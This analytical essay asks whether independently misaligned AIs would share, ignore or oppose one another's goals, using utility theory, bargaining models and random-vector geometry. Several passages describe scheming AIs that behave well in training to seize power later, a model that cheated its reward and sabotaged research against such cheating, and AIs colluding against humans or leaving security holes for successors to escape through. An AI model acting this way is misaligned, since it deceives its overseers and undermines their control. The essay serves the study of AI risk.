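# Would misaligned AIs' goals be indifferent to, in agreement with or opposed to each other?

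## Background: how several AIs could come to have different unintended goals

Several artificial intelligence (AI) systems might each end up with goals that their developers did not intend, and writers on AI safety disagree about how those goals would relate to one another. Suppose one AI wanted to make as many paperclips as possible and another as many staples. The first would object to staples only because they use steel that could have gone into paperclips. If each AI had all the steel it could use, neither would have a reason to care what the other did. Two AIs with goals about human freedom could be directly opposed, if one wanted people to have as much freedom as possible, even if that made them less safe, and the other wanted them to have as little as possible. Extra steel and energy would not settle this conflict, because any success for one would be a failure for the other. If both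 AIs wanted people to be free, each would have reason to welcome the other's success.

All of these AIs could count as misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals that their developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The term doesn't specify how one misaligned AI's goals relate to another's. Similarly, two people who both want to overthrow a government may want to replace it with the same thing or with opposite things. Saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it picks actions for the outcomes they tend to produce, whether or not it has feelings.

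### Goals and utility functions

An agent has a final goal when it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental goal when it wants something as a means to another goal. If an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips buys a steel mill, owning the mill is an instrumental goal, so the AI will sell the mill if it learns of a cheaper way to make paperclips.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The paperclip maker has a simple one, U(x) = the number of paperclips in outcome x. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. The paperclip maker would therefore choose an even chance of 300 paperclips or none, which has an expected utility of 150, over a guaranteed 100 paperclips,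 which has an expected utility of 100. Staples don't appear in the function, so two outcomes with equally many paperclips get the same number however many staples they contain.

This example goes back at least to 2003, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to show how arbitrary the goal of a superintelligence could be. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In his story, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the AI's goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because an agent judges such a change by its current goal, and the change generally makes that goal less likely to be achieved.

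### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine could therefore have a pointless goal, such as making paperclips. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so one could replace paperclips with staples without changing the search. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

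Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is truly good and then want it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, knowing what is good would not be enough. If Hume was wrong, an agent might still have some other desire strong enough to override what it learned, or it might be a superb planner without ever forming beliefs about what is good. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan extremely well. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines.

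The orthogonality thesis concerns only which goals are possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. An AI could want staples, or it could want people to be unfree, but the thesis alone is no basis for predicting which of these goals is more likely, or which goals several AIs would have at the same time.

AIs with entirely different goals can have reason to behave in the same way. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so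 it has reason to prevent that. It also has reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its utility function counts against robbing a bank to get the money.

Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, acquiring resources, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and perfecting one's technology. The paperclip maker and the staple maker have unrelated final goals, but they come into conflict because both need the same resource, steel.

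Bostrom thinks that even an AI that wanted only 32 paperclips might seek resources without limit so that it could keep recounting the paperclips, provided it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. But as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), seeking power usually requires sacrifices and may fail. Many people could use a billion dollars, for example, but few try to found a billion-dollar company. An AI with modest goals, or one that people can still easily stop, may do better not to seek vast resources.

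Bostrom's clearest cases of instrumental convergence involve a single superintelligence with no serious competitors. He concedes that where other powerful agents may exist, strategic considerations matter in ways that nobody fully understood at the time, and that an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. The case for instrumental convergence is therefore weakest in a world of many AIs, where the relations between their goals matter.

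### How a current model gets its dispositions

In Bostrom's 2003 story, designers choose a top-level goal and build it in. Developers of current AI models instead start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and train it in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text from an enormous, mostly human-written collection. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments more probable. Human text contains arguments, instructions, confessions and villains' monologues, so a network that predicts it well can write in the manner of many characters. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, which typically show how a helpful assistant would respond. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts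 answers or whole tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

The later stages of training have grown in importance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes large recent gains to "reasoning systems", which spend extra computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. It also describes AI agents that act in the world with limited human oversight as increasingly capable. A heise online news article about the report, *AI Safety Report 2026*, says that improvements increasingly come from refinements made after the initial training. This matters for comparing several AIs because developers use much the same public text in pretraining, but each makes its own choices about what to reward afterwards.

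A model can acquire unintended goals in two ways. First, the reward may differ from what the developers want. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* explains that because human raters make systematic errors, a deceitful act can earn a higher score than an honest one. Second, the model may learn something other than the reward. Suppose that raters score answers by how good they seem. The model might come to care about giving people true answers or about winning approval. As long as the raters judge well, both goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same score, so the reward does not favour either one. The goals lead to different behaviour later, when a false answer would win approval.

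The paperclip story is also an example of an unintended goal. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Paperclip maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has since explained the intended lesson this way: humans gave the AI some other goal, and its internal processes produced one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. Many readers had instead taken the story as a warning about careless instructions, in which someone asks for paperclips and gets far too many.

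Carlsmith examines an extreme form of this gap. An AI that understands its own training might behave well in order to gain power later. It could have almost any long-term final goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve nearly any of them. Carlsmith gave about a 25 percent chance that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level would behave this way if developers used the standard methods of the time. He also credits the researcher Katja Grace with the point that once the AI is behaving well for strategic reasons, the content of its goal no longer affects its score, so the goal might "float around" as training continues. Two such models could therefore get the same score on every test and have entirely different goals.

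AIs' goals might vary less than that. *Where I'm at with AI risk* accepts the orthogonality thesis but expects AIs that learn from vast amounts of human data to have goals like human ones, which are fuzzy, complex and subject to constraints, even if the AIs are somewhat misaligned. Bostrom in 2012 listed inheritance from humans as one way to predict an AI's goals, but he had in mind a digital copy of a particular brain. A model that learns from the writing of millions of people falls somewhere between that copy and his example of an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand.

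### What "independently arising" means

Two AIs' goals count as independent here if they come from separate training runs or separate developers and nobody designed them to match or clash. An AI that one army builds to defeat another army's AI falls outside the question, because its makers intended the conflict. Independent goals can still have common causes. For example, two developers who have never spoken can train on the same websites, and their AIs could develop the same unintended goals as a result.

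How independent AIs' goals are of each other is a matter of degree. Copies of a single model run on the same weights, so they share whatever final goal those weights produce. (A goal such as "that I keep running" is a partial exception, since "I" refers to a different copy each time.) Different fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model share their pretraining but differ in their later training. Successive models from one developer are partly independent, since they usually come from separate training runs but share methods, staff and much of their data. Models from different developers are the most independent that current practice offers, but their goals are still much less independent than two goals picked at random from everything an agent could want.

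AIs that are close on this scale can still have different goals. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an update that made it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess, even though a developer might regard the update as trivial. Carlsmith expects a model's values to be much more similar by default to those of its successors, or of a similar model from another laboratory, than to those of a given human. But he also thinks that different training might make AIs' motivations diverge, perhaps more than human values usually do.

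### Why the relation matters, and whether there are goals to relate

The answer affects whether misaligned AIs would fight, bargain or ally with each other, and therefore what people could do about them. One proposal is to have AIs monitor each other, on the theory that AIs misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with one another too and would have no loyalty to each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects this by analogy with colonial powers, which could hate each other and still divide up a third party's land because they negotiated with each other far more often than with the people who lived there. Carlsmith discusses a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a staple maximizer promises to share the gains of a takeover and hides the promise in its own code for a paperclip maximizer to find and verify. Carlsmith considers this a stretch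 for anything like current neural networks, since the staple maximizer would have to edit its own weights and the paperclip maximizer would have to be able to read them. AIs with the same goal wouldn't need to bargain. An earlier model might leave a security hole for a later one to escape through because it expected the later model to pursue their shared goal.

Such scenarios assume that each AI has a definite, lasting goal, but researchers disagree about whether current models have such goals. Some see the pattern of a model's choices as evidence of real preferences, while others suspect that the pattern changes with the wording of the question or with the persona, the character the model is playing. Carlsmith himself accepts that a model's goals may not be cleanly separable from its abilities, and may instead be a tangle of local rules of thumb, habits of attention and impulses. If so,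 two models might agree in one setting and oppose each other in another, without any further training.

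## What it means for two goals to be indifferent, in agreement or opposed

Two AIs, A and B, can fight over steel even if neither cares what the other would make from it. We can tell such a fight from a clash between final goals by imagining that each AI keeps the resources it has, and that B then finds a way to get more of what it wants from its own share. The goals are in agreement if this would make A better off, opposed if it would make A worse off, and indifferent if it would not affect A.

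### The fixed-resources test

If the staple maker learns to make 1,000 more staples from steel it already owns, the paperclip maker's utility doesn't change. But if an AI that wants people to be unfree gets better at controlling them with the computers it already has, an AI that wants them to be free is worse off, even though it has lost no resources.

Suppose two outcomes, x and y, differ only in that B achieves its goal more fully in x, so each agent has the same resources in both. A's goal agrees with B's if U_A(x) > U_A(y), is indifferent to it if U_A(x) = U_A(y), and is opposed to it if U_A(x) < U_A(y). The same comparison with A and B swapped determines how B's goal relates to A's.

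"Resources" has to cover anything that A could use as a means, including money and control over machines. Otherwise, two goals could seem to agree when achieving one is only useful for achieving the other. A paperclip maker that ships its product in stapled boxes would want cheap staples, but only because they help it deliver paperclips. It might also fear the staple maker's success, because a successful staple maker could afford more factories next year. The test holds those factories fixed too, so this fear does not count as opposition.

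AIs can compete for resources whether their goals are indifferent, in agreement or opposed. The paperclip maker and the staple maker are indifferent to each other's goals but compete for steel. Two AIs with opposite goals about freedom would compete for computing power both to use it and to keep it from each other. Two AIs that both want people to be free might compete for a data centre if each expected to use it better, but the loser would still value what the winner did with it.

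An AI that wants as few paperclips as possible is a simple example of opposition. Its utility is minus the number of paperclips, so every paperclip the maximizer makes is a loss to it. More steel wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the maximizer would make more paperclips and the minimizer would build more machines to melt them. In one way, the minimizer's goal is much closer to the maximizer's than the staple maker's is, because the minimizer and maximizer both care only about paperclips.

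The relation need not be mutual. Suppose A wants many paperclips and, as an end in itself, few staples, while B wants only staples. A cares how many staples B makes, but B doesn't care how many paperclips A makes. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) allows for such cases by giving each player a separate weight for every other player's payoff. Players with zero weights care only about their own payoff, those with positive weights are partly altruistic, and those with negative weights are partly spiteful. A's weight on B's payoff can be negative while B's weight on A's is zero.

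Psychologists have a related distinction that includes the situation as well as the goals. Coleman (2018) recounts in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions* that Morton Deutsch separated positively linked goals from negatively linked ones in his doctoral research at MIT. Deutsch had some groups of psychology students compete for grades on a curve and gave the members of other groups their group's average. When disagreements arose, students in the competitive groups tended to treat them as fights to win and often became defensive, while students in the cooperative groups tended to treat them as shared problems. Presumably both sets of students wanted much the same thing, a good grade, but the curve made good grades scarce, which is resource rivalry. Hostile behaviour between two AIs would therefore be weak evidence that their final goals were opposed, unless we knew what they were competing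 for.

### Degrees of agreement

Most pairs of goals would fall somewhere between complete agreement and complete opposition. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) uses correlation to measure how closely an agent's objective matches that of whoever controls a decision. The same measure works for two AIs. The correlation is 1 when their utilities rise and fall together in exact proportion, -1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when there is no linear relationship between them.

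The correlation between two AIs' goals depends on which outcomes you include and how likely each one is. Suppose one AI wants people to be free, another wants them to be safe, and four outcomes are equally likely: free and safe, free and unsafe, unfree and safe, unfree and unsafe. If each AI gives 1 to the outcomes it likes and 0 to the rest, the correlation is 0. A third AI that gives one point for freedom and one for safety has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them. Now suppose the only possible outcomes are free and unsafe or unfree and safe. The correlation between the first two AIs becomes -1, although their goals haven't changed. The third AI gives both outcomes one point, so it has no preference between them and its correlation with the others is undefined. *The Axiom of Consent* makes the set of outcomes and their probabilities part of the definition. Whether two AIs' goals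 are indifferent or opposed also depends on what is possible in the world where they act.

Comparing two utility functions also requires a common scale. An AI that counts paperclips singly has the same preferences as one that counts them in thousands, but its utility numbers are a thousand times larger. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) shifts each utility function to a common baseline and divides it by its size, without changing the agent's preferences. A correlation also puts the functions on a common scale, using each one's average and spread.

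*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) instead gives each pair of goals a probability of conflict between 0 and 1, separately for each problem area. Scoring the areas separately is useful because two AIs might agree about human freedom but clash over the treatment of animals, and a single score could average these to nearly zero. But the scale doesn't distinguish indifference from agreement. A paperclip maker and a staple maker with all the steel they could use would score 0, and so would two AIs that both want people to be free.

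### Goals that sound the same

Two goals can have the same description and still conflict. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Immanuel Kant mocks the idea that people would live in harmony because they all want happiness. Each person wants his own happiness, so the same word refers to many different objects. Kant compares this to a pledge King Francis I of France made about the Emperor Charles V when both wanted Milan: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also".

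If Francis wanted Milan only for its taxes and soldiers, the conflict was resource rivalry, and enough money and soldiers from elsewhere could have settled it. If he wanted to rule Milan for its own sake, his goal was opposed to Charles's, and how strongly depends on who else might have ruled the city. If only the two kings could rule it, one succeeds exactly when the other fails, so the correlation is -1. If a third ruler is as likely as either king, the correlation is -0.5, because Francis gains nothing from Charles's failure when the third ruler gets Milan.

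Words such as "I" and "my" cause a similar problem for AIs. Two AIs that each want "my own reward" want different things, because each cares about its own score. If resources are held fixed, neither has a reason to care whether the other's score is high, so their goals are indifferent. They could still become rivals, for example if both wanted control of the computer that assigns the scores. But if each AI wanted reward to be high no matter which AI received it, their goals would agree.

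It isn't clear which of these goals training would produce. In an online discussion of AIs that seek reward, Meinke questions the assumption that such an AI would care only about its own current attempt at a task. He suggests that pretraining may favour goals about something in the wider world. As mild evidence, he cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on its reward tried to sabotage research against such cheating. He thinks the model was trying to make things easier for future instances of itself. Even if he is right, the model's concern might extend only to its own successors, which would give it no stake in the reward of another developer's model.

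The goal of "my own survival" works in much the same way. Two AIs that each want to keep running are indifferent to each other's survival, provided there are enough computers for both. One might still try to destroy the other out of fear of being attacked, but this would be a means of staying alive. If each instead wanted its model's weights to survive, two copies of one model would agree, and two different models would still be indifferent.

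Two AIs that each want to be the most powerful have opposed goals, because at most one of them can succeed. The test needs adjusting here, because power consists partly of resources, so changing who has the most power while holding all resources fixed is impossible. The adjusted test holds only A's resources fixed and increases B's. Suppose B finds steel that A could never have reached. If A wants to make paperclips, it has lost nothing, but if it wants to be the most powerful, it may have dropped to second place. Doubling everyone's resources wouldn't help A regain first place, since the order would stay the same. The adjustment applies only to an AI that wants supremacy for its own sake. One that wants power in order to make paperclips has an ordinary resource rivalry with the others.

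### How opposition affects bargaining

The difference between rivalry and opposition matters most when two AIs could either divide what they want or fight over it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever go to war when both sides would do better to agree on the same result without fighting. In his example, two parties can agree on a division of $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole amount. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a version of this model in which war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If each has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the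 original total from fighting.

In both examples, each side cares only about its own share. The following original model illustrates what happens when each side also cares about the other's share. It combines Goldstein's version of war with a type of utility function that economists have used to model people. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, trace that type to John Ledyard, who in 1994 explained cooperation and altruism by supposing that people value others' payoffs as well as their own.

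Let the total be 1, and let A receive x and B receive 1 - x. Each AI uses its share to pursue its goal, so the size of the share stands for its success. A values its own share minus λ (lambda) times B's share, and B does likewise:

U_A = x - λ(1 - x)

U_B = (1 - x) - λx

When λ is zero, the AIs are indifferent to each other's success. When it is positive they are opposed, and when it is negative they partly agree. As long as λ is above -1, each AI would still rather have a resource itself than let the other have it, so the AIs are rivals for resources in every case below.

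If they fight, A wins with probability p. Fighting destroys a fraction c of the total, and the winner takes the remaining 1 - c. A's expected utility from fighting is therefore

(1 - c)[p - λ(1 - p)].

A prefers a peaceful division when its utility is higher than this, which works out as

x > (1 - c)p + cλ/(1 + λ).

The same calculation for B gives

x < (1 - c)p + c/(1 + λ).

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the bargaining range:

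c(1 - λ)/(1 + λ).

The chance of winning, p, moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width. The numerator, c(1 - λ), is the total utility the two AIs lose by fighting. Opposition makes this smaller, because each AI gains some utility from the other's losses, so there is less to gain from peace. The denominator, 1 + λ, is how much an AI's utility changes when a unit of resources passes from one to the other. Opposition makes this larger, so an AI loses more utility with each concession.

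With even odds and c = 0.2, the results are:

| λ | Relation | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | partial agreement | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0 | indifference | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | partial opposition | about 0.47 to 0.53 | about 0.07 |
| 1 | complete opposition | none | 0 |

At λ = 1, each AI cares only about how far it is ahead. Fighting destroys resources but on average leaves the gap where an equal division would have left it, so neither AI gains anything by avoiding the fight. Above 1, the two together would gain from the destruction itself. At the other end, as λ approaches -1, each AI cares almost as much about the other's share as about its own, and nearly any division is better than fighting. (The formula overstates the width when one of the limits falls outside 0 and 1, which doesn't happen in the table.)

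Research on trade supports this. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) constructs small markets where traders could gain a lot materially from exchange, but no trading equilibrium exists because some of them want others to do badly. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton makes the general point that such preferences shrink the range of outcomes that agents prefer to conflict. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with human-level abilities across the board.) Clifton considers it quite unlikely that an AI would value only another's failure, but weaker opposition would still make every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

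### Why agents might fight even when a bargain exists

Fearon found two main reasons why rational parties might fight even when a bargaining range exists. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. A state that seems stronger gets a better deal, so its rival can't rely on what it says about its army. In the $100 example, if both sides were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no division could give both that much.

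In the λ model, overconfidence narrows the range of divisions that both AIs prefer to fighting. If each AI gives itself a 55 percent chance of winning, their estimates add up to 110 percent, which is 10 points too many, and the range shrinks by (1 - c) × 0.10, or 0.08 when c is 0.2. Two indifferent AIs would still have a range of 0.12. At λ = 0.5 the range was only about 0.07 to begin with, so nothing would be left of it. With the same c, indifferent AIs could be overconfident by up to 25 points in total before the range vanished, but AIs with λ = 0.5 by only about 8.

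Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between AIs and people. AI abilities are hard to measure, and a test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. There would also be no similar earlier wars to learn from, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. This last reason is weaker for two AIs with similar training, because they might well analyse evidence in the same way, but the other reasons could still apply.

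Fearon's other main explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. If B will be much stronger next year, it can promise today to respect an equal division, but A couldn't enforce that promise later and may prefer to attack now. Goldstein argues that AI makes this problem worse because abilities can jump suddenly. Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that was allowed to improve itself would be stronger in the next negotiation, so even a limited permission could be hard to agree on.

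He adds that sides in a war often limit the fighting by tacitly recognising obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. He says AIs and people might lack boundaries that mean the same to both. This worry seems weaker for two AIs. Both would depend on data centres, for example, so each could spare the other's if the other did the same.

AIs might also have ways around these problems that states lack. Clifton suggests that an AI could let its rival inspect a copy of it, or that two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. But building such systems might take too long for an AI in a race, and early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could do either. Being good at commitment can also cause conflict, because two AIs might commit to incompatible demands before either learned what the other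 had committed to.

### Where the model is too simple

In the λ model, every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, which isn't true of many goals. If two indifferent AIs valued the square root of their share, the first units would matter most. With even odds and c = 0.2, both would then accept any division that gave each more than 0.2. That range of 0.60 is as wide as the one for partly agreeing AIs in the table. If they instead valued the square of their share, each would insist on about 0.57, so no division would satisfy both, even though neither would mind the other's success. They could still avoid the fight by tossing a coin, with the winner taking everything. How quickly an AI's returns diminish can therefore matter as much as how it regards the other's goal.

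If two AIs each want to be the most powerful, their goals are an extreme case of opposition. Any unequal division of resources gives one AI all it wants and the other nothing. Destroying a fifth of the resources doesn't change which AI comes first, so a coin toss would be no better for either AI than a fight at even odds.

Some stakes can't be divided. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can usually add payments, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. In principle, two princes could have alternated on the Spanish throne. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when a stake is indivisible, and that the real problem is therefore commitment. In Clifton's example, two countries agree to award a holy site by lottery. The loser has no reason to hand over the site unless something binds it to the result.

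A single λ also can't represent an agent that cares how an outcome came about. Capraro and Perc describe experiments in which one person proposes a split of $10 and another can reject it, leaving both with nothing. People accepted an 8–2 split more often when the proposer's only alternative was 10–0 than when it was 5–5. Language models learn from text by people who make such judgements, so their choices might also depend on more than the final shares.

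With more than two parties, agents that care only about their relative position may still have something to bargain over. International relations scholars argued about this after 1988, when Joseph Grieco added concern for relative gains to a standard model of cooperation between states. According to CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, Duncan Snidal replied that two states can cooperate more easily than this suggests when there are other states outside the arrangement. The λ model gives the same result. Suppose three AIs each value their own share minus the average of the other two. If A and B fight while C keeps what it has, A counts B's share at only half weight, so λ between A and B is 0.5 instead of 1. With c = 0.2, their bargaining range is about 0.07 of what they are disputing, while two such AIs alone would have no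 range. With eleven AIs, λ would be 0.1 and the range about 0.16, close to the 0.20 for AIs that don't care about each other's success at all.

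## The argument that unrelated goals compete only for matter and energy

If AIs got their goals from something like a lottery with a vast number of tickets, two of them would probably draw goals that had nothing to do with each other. The random-goals argument starts from this idea. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The space of possible goals is vast.
2. Training gives each AI a goal from somewhere in that space, more or less at random.
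3. Two goals chosen at random concern different things.
4. Most goals can use more resources.
5. Therefore, misaligned AIs would be indifferent to each other's aims, and rivals only over their shares of matter, energy and other resources.

The paperclip maker and the staple maker fit the argument, as would an AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to grow orchids. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that goals can conflict through resources without looking opposed. The theorem prover's computers and the orchid grower's greenhouses would both need land and electricity.

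### How rarely random goals agree or clash

To make the third premise precise, treat a goal as a list of n weights, one for each feature of the world that an agent could care about. (These are separate from the weights inside a neural network.) A positive weight means that the agent wants more of the feature, and a negative weight means that it wants less. Only the relative sizes matter, so we can scale each list until its squared weights add up to 1. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is then

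cos(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ.

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, -1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they have no features in common or their agreements and disagreements cancel out.

Suppose each list is equally likely to point in any direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) simplifies the calculation by choosing the axes so that b lies along the first one. Then b = (1, 0, …, 0), and the cosine similarity is a₁. Since a₁ is as likely to be negative as positive, its average is 0. The squares of the n weights in a add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/n. The variance of a₁ is therefore 1/n and its standard deviation is 1/√n. With 100 features the standard deviation is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01.

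Large values are much rarer than the standard deviation alone would suggest. By a bound in the same textbook, with 10,000 features fewer than one pair of goals in 100 trillion would have a cosine similarity above 0.1 or below -0.1. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the angle θ between two random lists. Its density is proportional to

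(sin θ)ⁿ⁻².

The sine is 1 at 90 degrees, where the cosine similarity is 0, and smaller everywhere else, so raising it to a large power makes it nearly zero except near 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, where the similarity is 0.5, the sine is about 0.87, and with 10,000 features the density is about 10⁻⁶²⁵ of its peak. The sine is the same at 120 degrees, where the similarity is -0.5, so strong opposition is as rare as strong agreement.

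Having more AIs doesn't change this much. A thousand AIs form 499,500 pairs, but Cai and colleagues' formula for the most extreme pairs implies that the most similar pair would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.05, and the most opposed pair about -0.05.

None of this determines how hard the AIs would compete for resources, because the weights describe what each AI would do with steel but not how much steel there is. Two AIs with a similarity of exactly 0 might fight over every ton or never meet. In the bargaining model above, they would have a λ of about zero, and AIs with that λ still preferred to own each resource themselves.

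### Where the argument appears

Writers on AI risk often use only parts of the argument. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment theory, argues that the space of possible utility functions is so vast that the best world a random one could lead to would, with very high probability, be as worthless by human values as one full of paperclips. This involves only one AI, so it leaves open how two such AIs would regard each other.

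The argument bears more directly on a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to have several very capable AIs check each other, with some proposing answers and others criticising or auditing them. Drexler thinks the AIs would find it hard to collude if they had different histories, information and objectives and could communicate only through limited channels. Yudkowsky replied that they wouldn't need similar utility functions to cooperate against people. He argued that they would have gains to share from cooperating unless their functions were negatives of each other or something equally exotic.

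Another participant in the debate drew the opposite conclusion from the same randomness. AIs with random long-term goals would nearly all want power, so they would be almost certain to end up in conflict. Only one of them could rebuild the galaxy in its own way, which would make the situation zero-sum, and any alliance would last only until one member was strong enough to break it. A third participant answered with a comparison like this one, in which the first number in each pair is A's utility and the second is B's:

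| Outcome | Unrelated goals | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| A controls the universe | 1, 0 | 1, -1 |
| B controls the universe | 0, 1 | -1, 1 |
| Both are destroyed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If two AIs' goals are unrelated, a coin toss for control of the universe is worth 0.5 to each AI, and the destruction of both is worth 0. Each would therefore prefer even a tiny chance of winning to the destruction of both. If their goals are opposed, losing is as bad as winning is good, so the coin toss is also worth 0 and neither AI has any reason to help the other survive a common threat.

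The defender of the zero-sum view replied that mutual destruction was very unlikely, since one side would eventually win. That removes the last row, so the two utilities always add up to 1. But the third participant also objected that a fight would use up resources that could have served somebody's goal, and that an AI might value the first half of the universe more than the second. Either is enough to leave room for a deal. The two sides disagree about how wars between AIs would go, and the random-goals argument has no premise about that.

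### Whether training picks goals at random

The space of possible goals is vast, but most of the probability could still lie in a small part of it. A huge number of twenty-word sentences are possible, for example, yet strangers often write nearly the same one when they decline an invitation. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in the debate over Drexler's proposal, granting that almost any coherent mind is possible but saying that the harsher question was which minds current training methods could reach.

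The phrase "at random" has no definite meaning until someone assigns a probability to each region of the space, and the argument doesn't do this. The calculation above made every direction equally likely. If instead each AI cares about exactly one of the 10,000 features, and is as likely to want less of it as more, the average similarity is still 0 and the standard deviation still 0.01. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) contains a short proof that covers both cases, since it requires only that flipping the signs or reordering the features doesn't change the probabilities. But two of these AIs have a 1 in 20,000 chance of having exactly the same goal and the same chance of having exactly opposite ones. Among a thousand such AIs, we should expect about 25 pairs of each kind. If every direction were equally likely, we would expect no pair to be anywhere near that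 similar or that opposed.

Arbital proposes a probability measure that treats each utility function U as a computer program and gives it a probability proportional to 2 to the power of -K(U), where K(U) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Every extra bit halves the probability, so simple goals get most of it. Exactly opposite goals aren't so rare under this measure, because turning a goal into its opposite takes only a minus sign. If the minus sign adds 10 bits, the opposite goal is about a thousandth as likely as the original. Arbital warns that the measure might need changes so that it doesn't put almost all the probability on extremely simple programs, and that a random utility function in this sense is not the utility function of an agent picked at random from those that actually exist.

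The 1/√n result also requires the weights to average zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), which concerns the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent text, states that random lists become nearly perpendicular only after one removes any dominant average they share. If AIs could want more of each feature but never less, all their weights would be positive. Two such lists, made from the absolute values of bell-curve numbers, have a similarity of about 0.64, however many features there are. Similarly, if each AI's list mixes a common part with a random part, and the common part supplies 30 percent of the squared length, any two lists will have a similarity of about 0.3, and adding features will not lower it.

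This makes the second premise the weakest of the four. Developers train networks on particular data and rewards rather than drawing goals from any of these distributions. If the data and rewards push different AIs towards some of the same features, the AIs' weights will have a common part. Training might also leave AIs with goals about only a few broad features, in which case strong agreement and strong opposition would both be common even if the weights were random.

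### Whether unrelated goals concern different things

A similarity of 0 also doesn't show whether two AIs care about the same features. The paperclip maker and the staple maker care about entirely different ones. But if all 10,000 weights are random, both AIs care about every feature and want opposite things for about half of them. Each is nearly indifferent to the other's overall success only because the gains and losses cancel.

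As with the AIs that wanted freedom and safety, the relation then depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose A wants more forests and fewer cities, B wants more of both, and each cares equally about forests and cities. The similarity is 0, but A is better off if B can only plant forests and worse off if B can only build cities. By contrast, nothing the staple maker does with its own steel matters to the paperclip maker.

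The third premise therefore holds only if goals are narrow as well as random. If each AI cares about 10 features out of 10,000, two AIs have about a 1 percent chance of sharing any. If each cares about 100, they have a better than even chance of sharing at least one. If each cares about 1,000, they will share about 100.

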